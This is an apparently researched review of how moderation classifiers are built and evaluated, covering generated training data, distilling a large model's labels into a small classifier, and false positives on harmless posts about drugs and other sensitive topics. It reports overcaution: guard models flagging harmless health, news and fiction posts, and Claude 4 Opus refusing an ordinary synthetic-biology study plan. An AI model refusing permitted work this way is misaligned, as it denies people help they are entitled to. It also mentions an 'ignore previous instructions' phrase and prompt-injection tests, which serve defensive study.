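The nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 0.907 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.782 on ToxicChat, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The first Llama Guard, trained on about the same number of examples, had scored 0.847 and 0.626. ShieldGemma started from a newer model, so the data alone may not explain the gain. Zeng and colleagues warn that ShieldGemma may interpret violations too conservatively.

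ShieldGemma was trained on 10,500 examples that people labelled under Google's policy. Generating the examples saved its developers the work of finding violations, but people still had to judge them. For a forum with a few volunteers, a smaller version of this approach may be the most practical use of generated data. The volunteers could have a model write 2,000 posts, then label the 200 that were hardest for the model to classify.

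### HaloGuard's rules for both sides of a boundary

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, adapts Anthropic's method. It describes two openly available classifiers, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, which check users' requests but not chatbots' answers. Their constitution covers more than one kind of harm and has 2,940 subcategories of prohibited and permitted content.

For each prohibited subcategory, the rules list the words it shares with legitimate content and the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For the forum's ban on giving drugs away, the words might include "left over" and "spare", and the legitimate uses might include a pharmacy's take-back scheme. A model then writes a harmful request and a harmless counterpart together, on the same topic and in similar words but with opposite intentions.

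The developers generated different data for two kinds of false positive. Some harmless requests resemble violations, such as a question about how fire investigators identify arson. Others are ordinary, but a classifier flags them because of an odd format or an aggressive tone. Of the 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. When the developers divided the data for training and testing, they kept each pair together, along with all its translations and variants, so that the test set would not include near-copies of training examples.

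The smaller model averaged an F1 of 90.9% across seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best competing open model, which has seven billion parameters. Several things make this lead hard to interpret:

- The generator imitated the style of real prompts, many of which came from the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat. Four of the seven benchmarks come from these collections. The developers didn't use the test portions, but the classifiers still had an advantage in style. On OpenAI's moderation set, which isn't among the listed sources, the smaller model led by a narrower 2.7 points.
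- The developers reviewed 1,420 of their models' apparent errors and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. Correcting those labels reduced the smaller model's rate of missed violations from 9.5% to 3.1%. But they reviewed only the cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed, so they couldn't find cases where both were wrong, and they judged by their own constitution.
- The published error rates are inconsistent. The larger model's false-positive rate is 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another.

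The developers also don't report what happens when they remove only the harmless counterparts, so Anthropic's ablation is still better evidence that examples of permitted content help.

### How generated data goes wrong

A generator covers only what the rules mention. If the forum's constitution didn't list take-back schemes as permitted, the training data might include "we collect unused tablets" only in posts labelled as violations. A test set generated from the same constitution wouldn't reveal the omission, because it would leave out take-back schemes too. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that they could reduce false positives by checking which harmless topics a classifier refused too often, adding those topics to the permitted list and retraining. When HaloGuard's developers noticed cases their categories didn't cover, they wrote extra examples by hand.

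Language models also have writing habits that forum members don't share. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated requests tend to be too clean, explicit and uniform, and they were longer than the developers had asked for. Translation made this worse, because models turned slang and fragments into polished sentences. A classifier trained on such text might recognise "I would like to sell my remaining oxycodone tablets" and miss "oxy 4 sale hmu". These habits do more damage when they differ between the labels. If the generator wrote every advert in the same cheerful tone, the classifier could learn to flag cheerfulness. Giving both posts in a pair the same style, as HaloGuard's pipeline does, makes that shortcut less useful.

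Wrong labels can enter at any step. When HaloGuard's developers asked a model to translate a request, it refused in Swahili. Their English keyword filter missed the refusal, which entered the data with a "harmless" label. They later checked for refusals by comparing meanings instead of words. Another check, meant to confirm that translations kept their harmful intent, rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that turned out to be accurate, so the developers switched it off for several African languages. At Anthropic, a model wrote new attacks and supposedly harmless requests, but many of those requests were too close to the prohibited categories. Sharma and colleagues left this data out of the everyday version because it made the labels less reliable.

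An imbalance between harmful and harmless training examples can teach the classifier a rule that isn't in the policy. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, so it learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then translated both kinds of request, but this only partly solved the problem. On a multilingual benchmark, the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute this to limited coverage of those languages in the training data, partly because translation models refused to translate many of the harmful requests.

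Performance can fall considerably on unfamiliar data, even in English. On the same benchmark, the smaller model flagged 22.1% of harmless requests, compared with 4.3% on the seven main benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, and suggest training on data that better represents real traffic. The forum could run a new classifier on live posts for a week without acting on the results, then have volunteers read the posts it flagged and a random sample of the rest.

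## Labelling real content with a large model to train a smaller classifier

The forum can have a large language model label real posts under its policy, rather than generate new ones, and then train a small classifier on those labels. Researchers call this distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. The forum pays to run the teacher once per training post, rather than every time a member writes something.

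Cost and speed were the original reasons for training a smaller classifier on a large model's labels. In January 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti wrote that general-purpose language models cost too much per item and were too slow for real-time moderation. A smaller classifier can be small enough to run without a graphics card. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues trained one with 66 million parameters on a larger classifier's labels, and it took about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor (*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, 2026).

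### From stored posts to a student

For the forum's drug rule, the method has five steps:

1. Sample stored posts, some at random and some from places where violations are likely.
2. Give the teacher the policy with each post and record its verdict.
3. Find the posts on which the teacher is uncertain, for example by asking several times, and either discard them or send them to a volunteer.
4. Train the student on the remaining posts, giving extra weight to rare categories.
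5. When the policy changes, have the teacher label the stored posts again and retrain the student.

Random sampling alone finds few violations. If one post in 1,000 offers drugs, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 20 offers. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with offensive adverts in Google's search results. They started with adverts that people had labelled offensive, linked them to others with similar images or landing pages, and spread the label along the links. They then used adverts that scored above a threshold to find borderline examples. This method finds violations that resemble known ones, so the forum would still need random posts to catch a dealer who used new slang.

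Discarding uncertain posts can also remove examples near the policy boundary, which are the most useful for training the student. "How do I get rid of leftover pills?" might be one of them. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) proposes keeping such posts and having the teacher give several possible labels for each. Its analysis suggests that a student trained on the teacher's top two labels can tolerate more labelling errors than one trained only on the first. This method suits a policy with many categories. If the only labels are "violates" and "allowed", listing both gives the student no information.

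### OpenAI's process for checking the teacher

The forum should find out whether the teacher understands the policy before it labels thousands of posts. OpenAI described a way to do this with GPT‑4 in August 2023:

1. Policy experts choose a small number of examples and label them under the policy. This is the "golden set".
2. GPT‑4 labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT‑4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the policy and clarify the text.
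4. They repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied.

As an optional last step, OpenAI suggested using GPT‑4's labels to train a much smaller model. It published no accuracy figures for the smaller model. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found that GPT‑4 did worse than experienced moderators but better than people with light training.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform that makes testing against a golden set a formal requirement. The platform uses a language model's labels only if they are close enough to those of policy experts, and it repeats the test on fresh examples in case the policy, the content or the model has changed. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 within about 0.5%, both in relative terms.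 The platform uses the labels to estimate how common violations are rather than to train a student, but the same check would work for both.

A small golden set can miss a serious fault. If it has 100 posts and only two are medication questions, a teacher that mislabels only those two still matches the experts' labels on 98% of the posts.

### Two deployments in Google's advertising business

Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, used a language model to enforce a policy against sexually suggestive and similar adverts. They started with 400 million images collected over 30 days and selected fewer than 0.1% for review. To do this, they removed duplicates and looked for images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with a record of them. The model labelled these images, and the system copied each label to near-identical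 ones, which doubled the number of adverts labelled as violations. The process helped remove more than 15% of the views that violating image adverts would have received under this policy.

Google used only part of this method, because it copied labels between similar images instead of training a smaller classifier on them. It also depended on labelled data, because policy experts used a small labelled set to choose the prompt's wording and the team then tuned the prompt further on a labelled training set.

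Two years later, Kumar, Xi and colleagues described a system that does train a smaller model, or student. It looks for adverts that are offensive only in combination with a search, such as a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone searching for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. A version of Google's Gemini model labelled billions of pairs of searches and adverts, and the student, a small network, was trained only on those labels. The system handles about 100 billion pairs a day. In a live experiment, the student cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous classifier, with no increase in false positives.

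The student outperformed the previous classifier, which had trained only on human labels. The teacher had also trained on human labels, rather than working from a written policy alone, so the result supports using a large model to extend a limited set of human judgements. The student also had a different design and millions of extra borderline examples, although the team reports that making the old classifier more complex hadn't helped. Another Gemini-based model judged the live experiment and may have shared some of the teacher's mistakes. On a separate test set with human labels, however, the student more than doubled the old classifier's area under the precision-recall curve.

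### Why random errors fade and systematic ones don't

Suppose the forum's teacher labels 10,000 posts, 500 of which are permitted medication questions like the one about diazepam. One teacher might mislabel a random 5% of posts. Another might flag all 500 medication questions and label everything else correctly.

| | Random errors | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | about 500 | 500 |
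| Teacher's accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Medication questions labelled "violates" | about 25 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Score the student learns for them | about 0.05 | about 1 |
| Student's verdict at a threshold of 0.5 | allowed | violates |

In the first case, nothing in the wording distinguishes the 25 wrongly labelled questions from the other 475. The student minimises its training loss by giving all of them a score near 0.05, the share labelled "violates", so it allows every one and ends up more accurate than its teacher. In the second case, the student learns that medication questions break the rule because every such example it sees is labelled "violates", and collecting more posts would only make it more confident of this.

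Random errors only partly average out. A student with enough capacity can memorise individual wrong labels, especially in a small dataset. Random errors also do more damage when violations are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 posts were violations, a 5% error rate would leave about 95 correct "violates" labels and 495 wrong ones. Once the teacher gets more than half of a group wrong, the majority label is the wrong one. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that classifiers tolerated random errors up to such a tipping point. Accuracy suffered at much lower error rates when the errors depended on an item's features and fell on the items with the clearest correct label.

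Language models' errors tend to depend on the content too. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model's mistakes reflected relationships between the categories, unlike the random errors that researchers often add to test a training method.

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that all seven language models they tested over-flagged comments containing "you" to some degree. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku label 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated for toxicity. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article"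 toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Overall agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem. In one comparison, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma did. Yet Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising deeper in a thread, where people address one another more, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling. Yue and Vance didn't train a small classifier on these labels, but one could easily learn such a regular pattern. On the forum, it might then flag members who answer health questions with "you should ask your pharmacist".

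Students do inherit their teachers' errors in practice. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports that, in a test on finding names in text, the teacher had also got wrong 79% of the names its student missed, although some of those may be hard for any model. In *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a chess model, a student distilled from a labelling model lost the random variation in its teacher's answers but had a similar error rate, at 4.5% against the teacher's 4.7%.

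Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express the distinction as a sum. Let *P* be the correct probabilities of each label, *P*ₛ the teacher's and *P̂* the student's:

student's error ≈ KL(*P* ‖ *P*ₛ) + average of KL(*P*ₛ ‖ *P̂*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term measures how far the teacher is from the correct labels. The second measures how far the student is from the teacher, and it is the only term that more training posts can reduce.

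### Finding a mistake the teacher makes every time

Asking the teacher three times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) did this for emotion labels. Majority voting wouldn't help with the medication questions, because the teacher would flag them every time. Discarding uncertain items wouldn't help either if the teacher is confidently wrong.

Lu and Smith tested two ways of finding bad labels on a set of hateful and offensive tweets. Using human labels to replace those with the most uncertain probabilities did not improve the student's accuracy, which was 83.9% before and 81.6% after. Replacing labels that changed when the prompt used different examples raised it to 89.2%, but this required several labelling runs as well as human labels.

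The forum could instead have volunteers check a sample from each kind of post, including at least 50 medication questions. If the teacher flagged nearly all of those questions, the forum could clarify the policy or correct the labels directly. Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected labels from their teacher, which often missed personal information, by adding the right category to 1,711 examples that they knew contained it. CoPE's binocular labelling could miss such an error. Having the teacher audit the finished student, as Google does on samples of live traffic, would not catch it.

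### Student and teacher on the same reference labels

Measuring what distillation loses requires scoring both the student and the teacher against labels that the teacher didn't produce. Cruz Filho and colleagues did this with prompts from public safety benchmarks. Their teacher, Llama Guard 3, labelled about 97,000 training prompts in 7.9 hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and they trained several students on its labels. Macro-F1 below is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for seven harm categories.

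| | Macro-F1 | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, the teacher (8 billion parameters) | 0.556 | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student (0.5 billion) | 0.503 | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student (66 million) | 0.500 | 77.1% | 10.3% |
| Student that only counts words and letter sequences | 0.529 | not reported | 25.2% |

The Qwen student came fairly close to a teacher 16 times its size. Its false-positive rate was lower, but the difference means little because it was only six prompts out of 600. The word-counting student had the best macro-F1 of any student, but only because that test contained no harmless prompts. In other testing, it flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts.

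When the researchers removed step 4's extra weight for rare categories, the share of harmful prompts that another small student flagged fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. The experiment used the teacher's existing harm categories, so it doesn't show how well a student learns a new written policy. The reference labels were also converted from other taxonomies, and nobody checked the conversions against human judgement.

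Other studies compare students trained on machine labels with students trained on human ones. On Lu and Smith's tweets, students trained on human labels reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 86.9% and 83.9% for those trained on labels from two small Qwen models. On film reviews, where the task is just to tell praise from criticism, the gap was under one point. The Qwen models were weak even for 2025, so these gaps are a poor guide to how well a current model's labels would work.

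Using more machine labels can close some of the gap with human labels. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than those trained on the same number of machine labels. With 11,451 machine labels, the gap narrowed to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The machine labels cost less than $0.70, including a trial of three candidate teacher models.

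### Real posts compared with generated ones

Real posts have the slang, typing errors and odd requests that synthetic examples often lack. Lu and Smith point out that a developer with plenty of unlabelled text can avoid one source of error by using it, because the large model then has to approximate only the labels, not the text too. Real posts also give the student examples of permitted content that nobody thought to list in a constitution, such as a pharmacy's take-back scheme.

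Generated data is better for privacy than real posts. The forum's posts include details of members' health, and the forum would have to keep these posts for later relabelling, perhaps including some that members had since deleted. If another company runs the teacher, the forum also has to send it the posts. Running an openly available teacher on the forum's own computer avoids this, but the forum still has to store the posts.

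Generated data is also better for rare violations. If one post in 1,000 offers drugs, the forum would need half a million posts to find 500 offers, whereas a generator can write 500 in an afternoon. Ahmed and colleagues combined the two sources by training on synthetic violations and real legitimate adverts.

When the policy changes, relabelling 100,000 short stored posts would cost about $5 at the average price in the cybersecurity study, though including a long policy in every prompt would raise that. The forum could also compare the teacher's old and new labels and have volunteers read the posts whose labels changed, which might expose a badly worded rule before it affects anyone. But if the rule now covers nicotine vapes and members have rarely mentioned them, the forum will have few relevant posts to relabel and would have to generate examples or wait for members to post some.

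Either way, the student needs retraining. Systems that look up examples when they classify can adapt without retraining. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* that they enforced against new violation patterns within days. A forum that uses a student could also respond quickly by having the teacher classify live posts under the new rule until the retrained student is ready.

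## False positives on harmless content about sensitive topics

A classifier that flags every medication question is making a common kind of mistake. Health questions, news reports, fiction, victims' accounts, research and posts about identity groups often share words and subjects with prohibited content, and classifiers wrongly flag them for that reason. On the drug forum, these three posts are all harmless:

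- "My testosterone gel gives me a rash. Have any other trans men had this?" (Testosterone is a controlled drug in some countries.)
- "The man who sold my brother fentanyl got eight years today."
- "'Forty for the strip,' Mara said, and he counted out the notes." (This comes from a member's short story.)

If a forum removes flagged posts automatically, it also removes some that its rules allow, and someone asking about a dangerous drug combination may not get an answer. If volunteers check every flag first, they spend time on the mistaken ones.

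### Errors by the model, the policy and the reference label

A wrong flag doesn't always mean that the model misapplied the policy. Suppose a classifier using the forum's rule flags these posts:

| Post | Verdict under the rule's text | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I drink while I'm taking the diazepam my doctor prescribed?" | Allowed | The model reacted to the topic |
| "Our pharmacy will take your unused codeine." | Violates | The rule lacks an exception |
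| "How much diazepam is a fatal dose?" | Open to dispute | Reviewers may disagree about the label |

The rule allows questions about safety, so a classifier that flags the first post has responded to the drug's name or the subject instead of applying the rule. Models can make this mistake even when the policy directly addresses it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a criterion under which sensitive expressions make a text unsafe only if they are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, so a brief mention is safe. Some models still flagged inoffensive texts with positive or event-related wording.

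The pharmacy's post is a different problem because the forum's rule still has no exception for take-back schemes, so a classifier that flags the post has followed the text. The flag is a false positive only because the moderators want such posts to stay up. A model that applied the rule more accurately would make this error more consistently, and the forum can fix it only by adding an exception.

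A policy can also contain the right exception and contradict it elsewhere. Bluesky's policy, which *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reproduces, includes "triggering stories" in its definition of self-harm content. Its guidelines protect survivor stories and personal accounts of recovery if they carry the appropriate label. A post about recovering from self-harm could fall under both the definition and the exception.

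The question about a fatal dose may not have one correct label. One volunteer might imagine it came from a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, and allow it as a safety question. Another might worry that the writer is suicidal and want a person to step in. Whichever label it stores, the forum will count as errors some verdicts that a reasonable reviewer would defend.

To find the cause of a wrong flag, the forum could ask two volunteers to judge the post twice, first by the rule's text and then by what they think the forum should allow. If the text allows the post, the model made the mistake. If the text prohibits it but both volunteers want to keep it, the policy needs an exception. If the volunteers disagree with each other, the correct label is uncertain.

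### Why a small false-positive rate matters

If π is the prevalence of violations, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

If a platform receives a million posts and 1% violate its policy, a classifier with 90% recall finds 9,000 of the 10,000 violations. The number of wrong flags depends on its false positive rate on the other 990,000 posts.

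| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.2% | 9,000 | 1,980 | 82% |

Better recall would barely improve the precision in the first row. Even if the classifier found every violation, its precision would be only 34% with a 2% false-positive rate.

A low overall false-positive rate can also hide a high rate on one subject. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag 30% of harmless posts about medicines but only 0.1% of other harmless posts. On a general platform where 2% of harmless posts are about medicines, its false-positive rate is about 0.7%, which may look acceptable. On a forum where 60% of harmless posts are about medicines, the rate is about 18%. A rate measured on general traffic can therefore be far too low an estimate for a community that discusses a sensitive subject.

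### False-positive rates on Bluesky posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports precision and recall for its random posts. Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate, where *P* is the precision:

*F* = π*R*(1 − *P*) / ((1 − π)*P*)

Gemini 3.5 Flash had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55. At a prevalence of 2.7%, this implies a false positive rate of about 1.5%, or 15 wrong flags among 973 harmless posts. The next table gives the derived rates for the random posts beside the share of posts from verified organisations that each model flagged. The annotators judged all the organisational posts harmless.

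| | Harmless random posts flagged (derived) | Organisational posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Mistral base model | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, its own taxonomy | 10.8% | 15.3% |
| Shieldstral | 32.7% | 7.3% |

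These estimates are rough. The paper's other prevalence figure, 2.4%, would give rates of 1.3% for Gemini and 3.2% for GPT‑5.6 Terra. But both models clearly flagged some harmless random posts, so the zeros in the last column don't mean they avoid false positives in general.

The organisational posts are an easy test because of how the researchers chose them. They came from 194 verified accounts belonging to news media, scientific and academic bodies, governments and charities. The researchers removed posts that Bluesky had labelled and posts that quoted other posts. Two annotators agreed on all 1,000 organisational posts, although they had disagreed about 31 of the random ones. Professional accounts presumably post little swearing, sarcasm or personal disclosure, which are harder to judge.

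Llama Guard 4 with its own taxonomy was the exception, flagging a larger share of the organisational posts than of the harmless random ones. This may be because news outlets and governments often write about crime, elections and war, which are close to Meta's categories. A classifier that reacts to these subjects would tend to flag professional news even when it is harmless.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

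Some tests consist largely of harmless content that classifiers are likely to flag by mistake. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, along with similar prompts that really are dangerous, because otherwise a classifier that allowed everything would get a perfect score. NotInject tests for false positives in prompt injection detection. Its prompts are all harmless but contain words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", so developers need to combine it with a test that contains real attacks.

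In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed an XSTest prompt mentioning credit card details to several guard models from left to right and recorded the estimated probability that it was unsafe. In the conventional guard models, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving the phrase could reverse it even though the request stayed the same.

XSTest is also one of seven benchmarks that Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined into a single test. Hu took about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful, and gave every model the same instruction to flag unsafe content or leave it alone. These are the average error rates for seven general-purpose models:

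| | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama (8 billion) | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT‑5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT‑4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama 3.1 flagged almost everything. R1-Distill-Llama, a version of the same model trained to reason before answering, had about a fifth of the false-positive rate but missed nearly three times as many harmful items. The better-balanced general-purpose models flagged more harmless items on XSTest than on a benchmark of ordinary dialogue.

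Hu also tested four dedicated classifiers. They had fewer false positives than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories they were built for. On Bluesky, however, the dedicated classifiers had more false positives than the best general-purpose models. These findings are compatible because most of Hu's general-purpose models are small and old and received one general instruction, whereas those tested on Bluesky were newer and had a policy of about 3,000 words.

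An operator shouldn't put Hu's false-positive rates directly into the prevalence formula. The benchmarks contain far more deceptive items than ordinary traffic does, and each uses its own definition of harm, which the models didn't receive as a policy. One counts immoral actions as content to flag.

### GLiGuard's errors and the labels behind them

Zaratiana and colleagues inspected a sample of GLiGuard's errors across five benchmarks. They didn't count how often each kind occurred, but their examples show several patterns:

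- GLiGuard flagged a question about charging for a newsletter as non-violent crime, apparently because of the word "charge".
- It flagged "Like a gun?" as violence, although such a short fragment could mean almost anything.
- It flagged a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate, and one about asking someone on a date as sexual content.
- It flagged a prompt that began by telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, although the writer only wanted it to act as a marketing expert.

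NotInject tests for the kind of error in the last example. In all four cases, the request was harmless, but its words or subject would appear more often in harmful content.

Other apparent false positives come from doubtful benchmark labels. One benchmark labelled "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" safe, so GLiGuard's flag counted as an error. The same happened with "How much is a fatal dose?" Zaratiana and colleagues consider both flags justified. The drug forum might allow the second question, however, so even a carefully relabelled benchmark wouldn't show whether flagging it there is correct.

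Some benchmark items had doubtful "unsafe" labels, including a question about how to "wipe out the competition" and a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*. Annotators had also labelled fragments such as "Yes, that is the one" unsafe because they had seen the whole conversation, whereas GLiGuard received only the fragment. In OpenAI's moderation set, the harmful items that the researchers found GLiGuard had missed were all personal accounts of injury or self-harm. A policy that prohibits any description of self-harm would cover some of these accounts, but one that protects people who describe their own experience would allow them.

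Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that GLiGuard's actual false-positive rate is lower than its benchmark scores suggest. This is plausible, but like HaloGuard's developers, they reviewed their own model and looked only at cases where it disagreed with the benchmark.

### Identity groups, sex education and science

Hu's test includes items from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about groups of people. Some are hostile without containing a slur, and others mention a group harmlessly. Hu counted statements that people had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for toxicity as harmful and those rated 1 or 2 as harmless, and left out those rated 3. In one pair of examples, Llama 3.1 and Mistral flagged a harmless personal disclosure, while OLMo 2 allowed a statement that excluded a group without using a slur. Both errors could result from the models judging the words instead of the meaning.

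*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits how such systems treat content about identities. It compares three guard models with four filters that developers use to clean language models' training data. It cites earlier research which found that blocklists used for this cleaning suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as harmless mentions of body parts.

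The guards in the audit often disagreed. Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. On one subset of the texts, 68.6% of Llama Guard's verdicts fell under intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard put 22.8% of its verdicts under "Politically Sensitive Topics" and 19.7% under sexual content. An operator who switches guards may therefore start flagging different harmless posts. A category such as "politically sensitive" also makes the topic a reason to flag, so a model can apply it correctly and still flag harmless discussion. These figures are not false-positive rates, because they don't show which guard was right.

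Claude 4 Opus refused an ordinary educational request for a plan to study synthetic biology, according to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated more than 410,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and compared the answers of 12 chatbots. The synthetic biology request was among those on which Claude 4 Opus and a closely related model, Claude 4 Sonnet, disagreed strongly.

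The researchers attribute the refusal to the constitutional classifier that Anthropic had deployed with Opus, which focuses particularly on biological risks. Two of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the explanation somewhat more credible. They report many unnecessary refusals on biology but give no false-positive rate. They also selected requests on which the models disagreed, so their sample can't show how often ordinary students were blocked. The example also doesn't show whether the classifier reacted to the subject or the constitution lacked a permitted category for this kind of coursework.

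### Adding exceptions to the policy

Written exceptions are the simplest remedy because the operator only has to edit the policy. Detailed rules with exceptions roughly halved the share of random Bluesky posts that models flagged. In the paper's results for Llama Guard 4, a more suitable policy did not lead to more missed violations. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, replacing Llama Guard's own taxonomy with Bluesky's policy raised recall from 0.53 to 0.61. On similar posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled, recall rose from 0.47 to 0.52 and precision from 0.61 to 0.66. These figures are more reliable than those for the random posts because the two subsets contain hundreds of violations. But the new policy changed the prohibitions as well as adding exceptions, so the exceptions may not explain the improvement.

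Exceptions also give people a way to evade the policy. GLiGuard missed several harmful requests presented as fiction, including one about a novelist whose character discovers a software vulnerability. On the forum, a seller could write "Mara has a strip of oxy for forty, message her" and call it a story. The forum could reduce this risk by tying the exception to something visible in the post, such as by allowing fiction unless it invites readers to get in touch. This rule would still miss sellers who advertise without an invitation.

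An exception in the policy works only if the model applies it. If a classifier flags the diazepam question even though the policy already exempts safety questions, repeating the exemption may not help.

### Training on harmless examples

If a classifier flags harmless content because of its topic, developers can train it on harmless examples about that topic. The best evidence that this helps comes from Anthropic's experiment with its constitutional classifiers, where removing the generated harmless examples from training greatly reduced the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive limit. An operator could use such training to catch more violations at the same false-positive rate, or to lower that rate without missing more violations.

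Training on harmless examples doesn't eliminate false positives. HaloGuard's smaller model was trained on many such examples and still flagged more than a fifth of harmless English requests on one benchmark. Such training can also lower recall, because the classifier learns to allow violations if some of the supposedly harmless examples violate the policy.

Lek and colleagues changed the training objective instead. A conventional guard only has to predict the word "safe" or "unsafe", so it can succeed by finding one revealing phrase. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how likely the whole text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two:

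score = log *P*(text | unsafe) − log *P*(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". To estimate the two probabilities, the model hides some of the words and tries to reconstruct them under each label, so every part of the text can contribute to the score. In the forum's question, "diazepam" might add 2.0, while "Can I drink while I'm taking the" might subtract 0.9 and "my doctor prescribed" might subtract 1.8. These invented figures total −0.7, so the model would allow the question.

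Lek and colleagues report that LLaDA-Guard flags fewer harmless prompts that contain dangerous-looking words. But they trained it on 40,000 examples from two general safety datasets, and it classifies prompts as "safe" or "unsafe" without taking a policy as input, so the forum would have to retrain it to apply the drug rule.

### Considering the harmless reading first

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a model called ARBITER to write out the strongest harmless interpretation of a prompt and the strongest harmful one, compare them, and give a verdict. For "How do I get rid of leftover pills?", the harmless interpretation would be that someone is clearing out a medicine cabinet, and the harmful one that they are looking for a buyer. This is meant to stop the model from settling on one interpretation too early, which can cause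 a false positive or a missed violation.

The published scores don't establish that ARBITER's method reduces false positives. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports scores for ARBITER and another eight-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. When both were trained on the Aegis 2.0 dataset, ARBITER's F1 was 1.5 points higher on Aegis 2.0 and 0.8 points higher on WildGuardMix. When both were trained on WildGuardMix, ARBITER's F1 was 0.9 points higher on that dataset but about 2 points lower on Aegis 2.0. F1 reflects both false positives and missed violations, so even a clear gain could come from finding more violations.

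Writing out two interpretations and a comparison is also slow. The second paper describes a version that does most of this reasoning without producing text. It ran 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER when handling one prompt at a time.

### Raising the threshold

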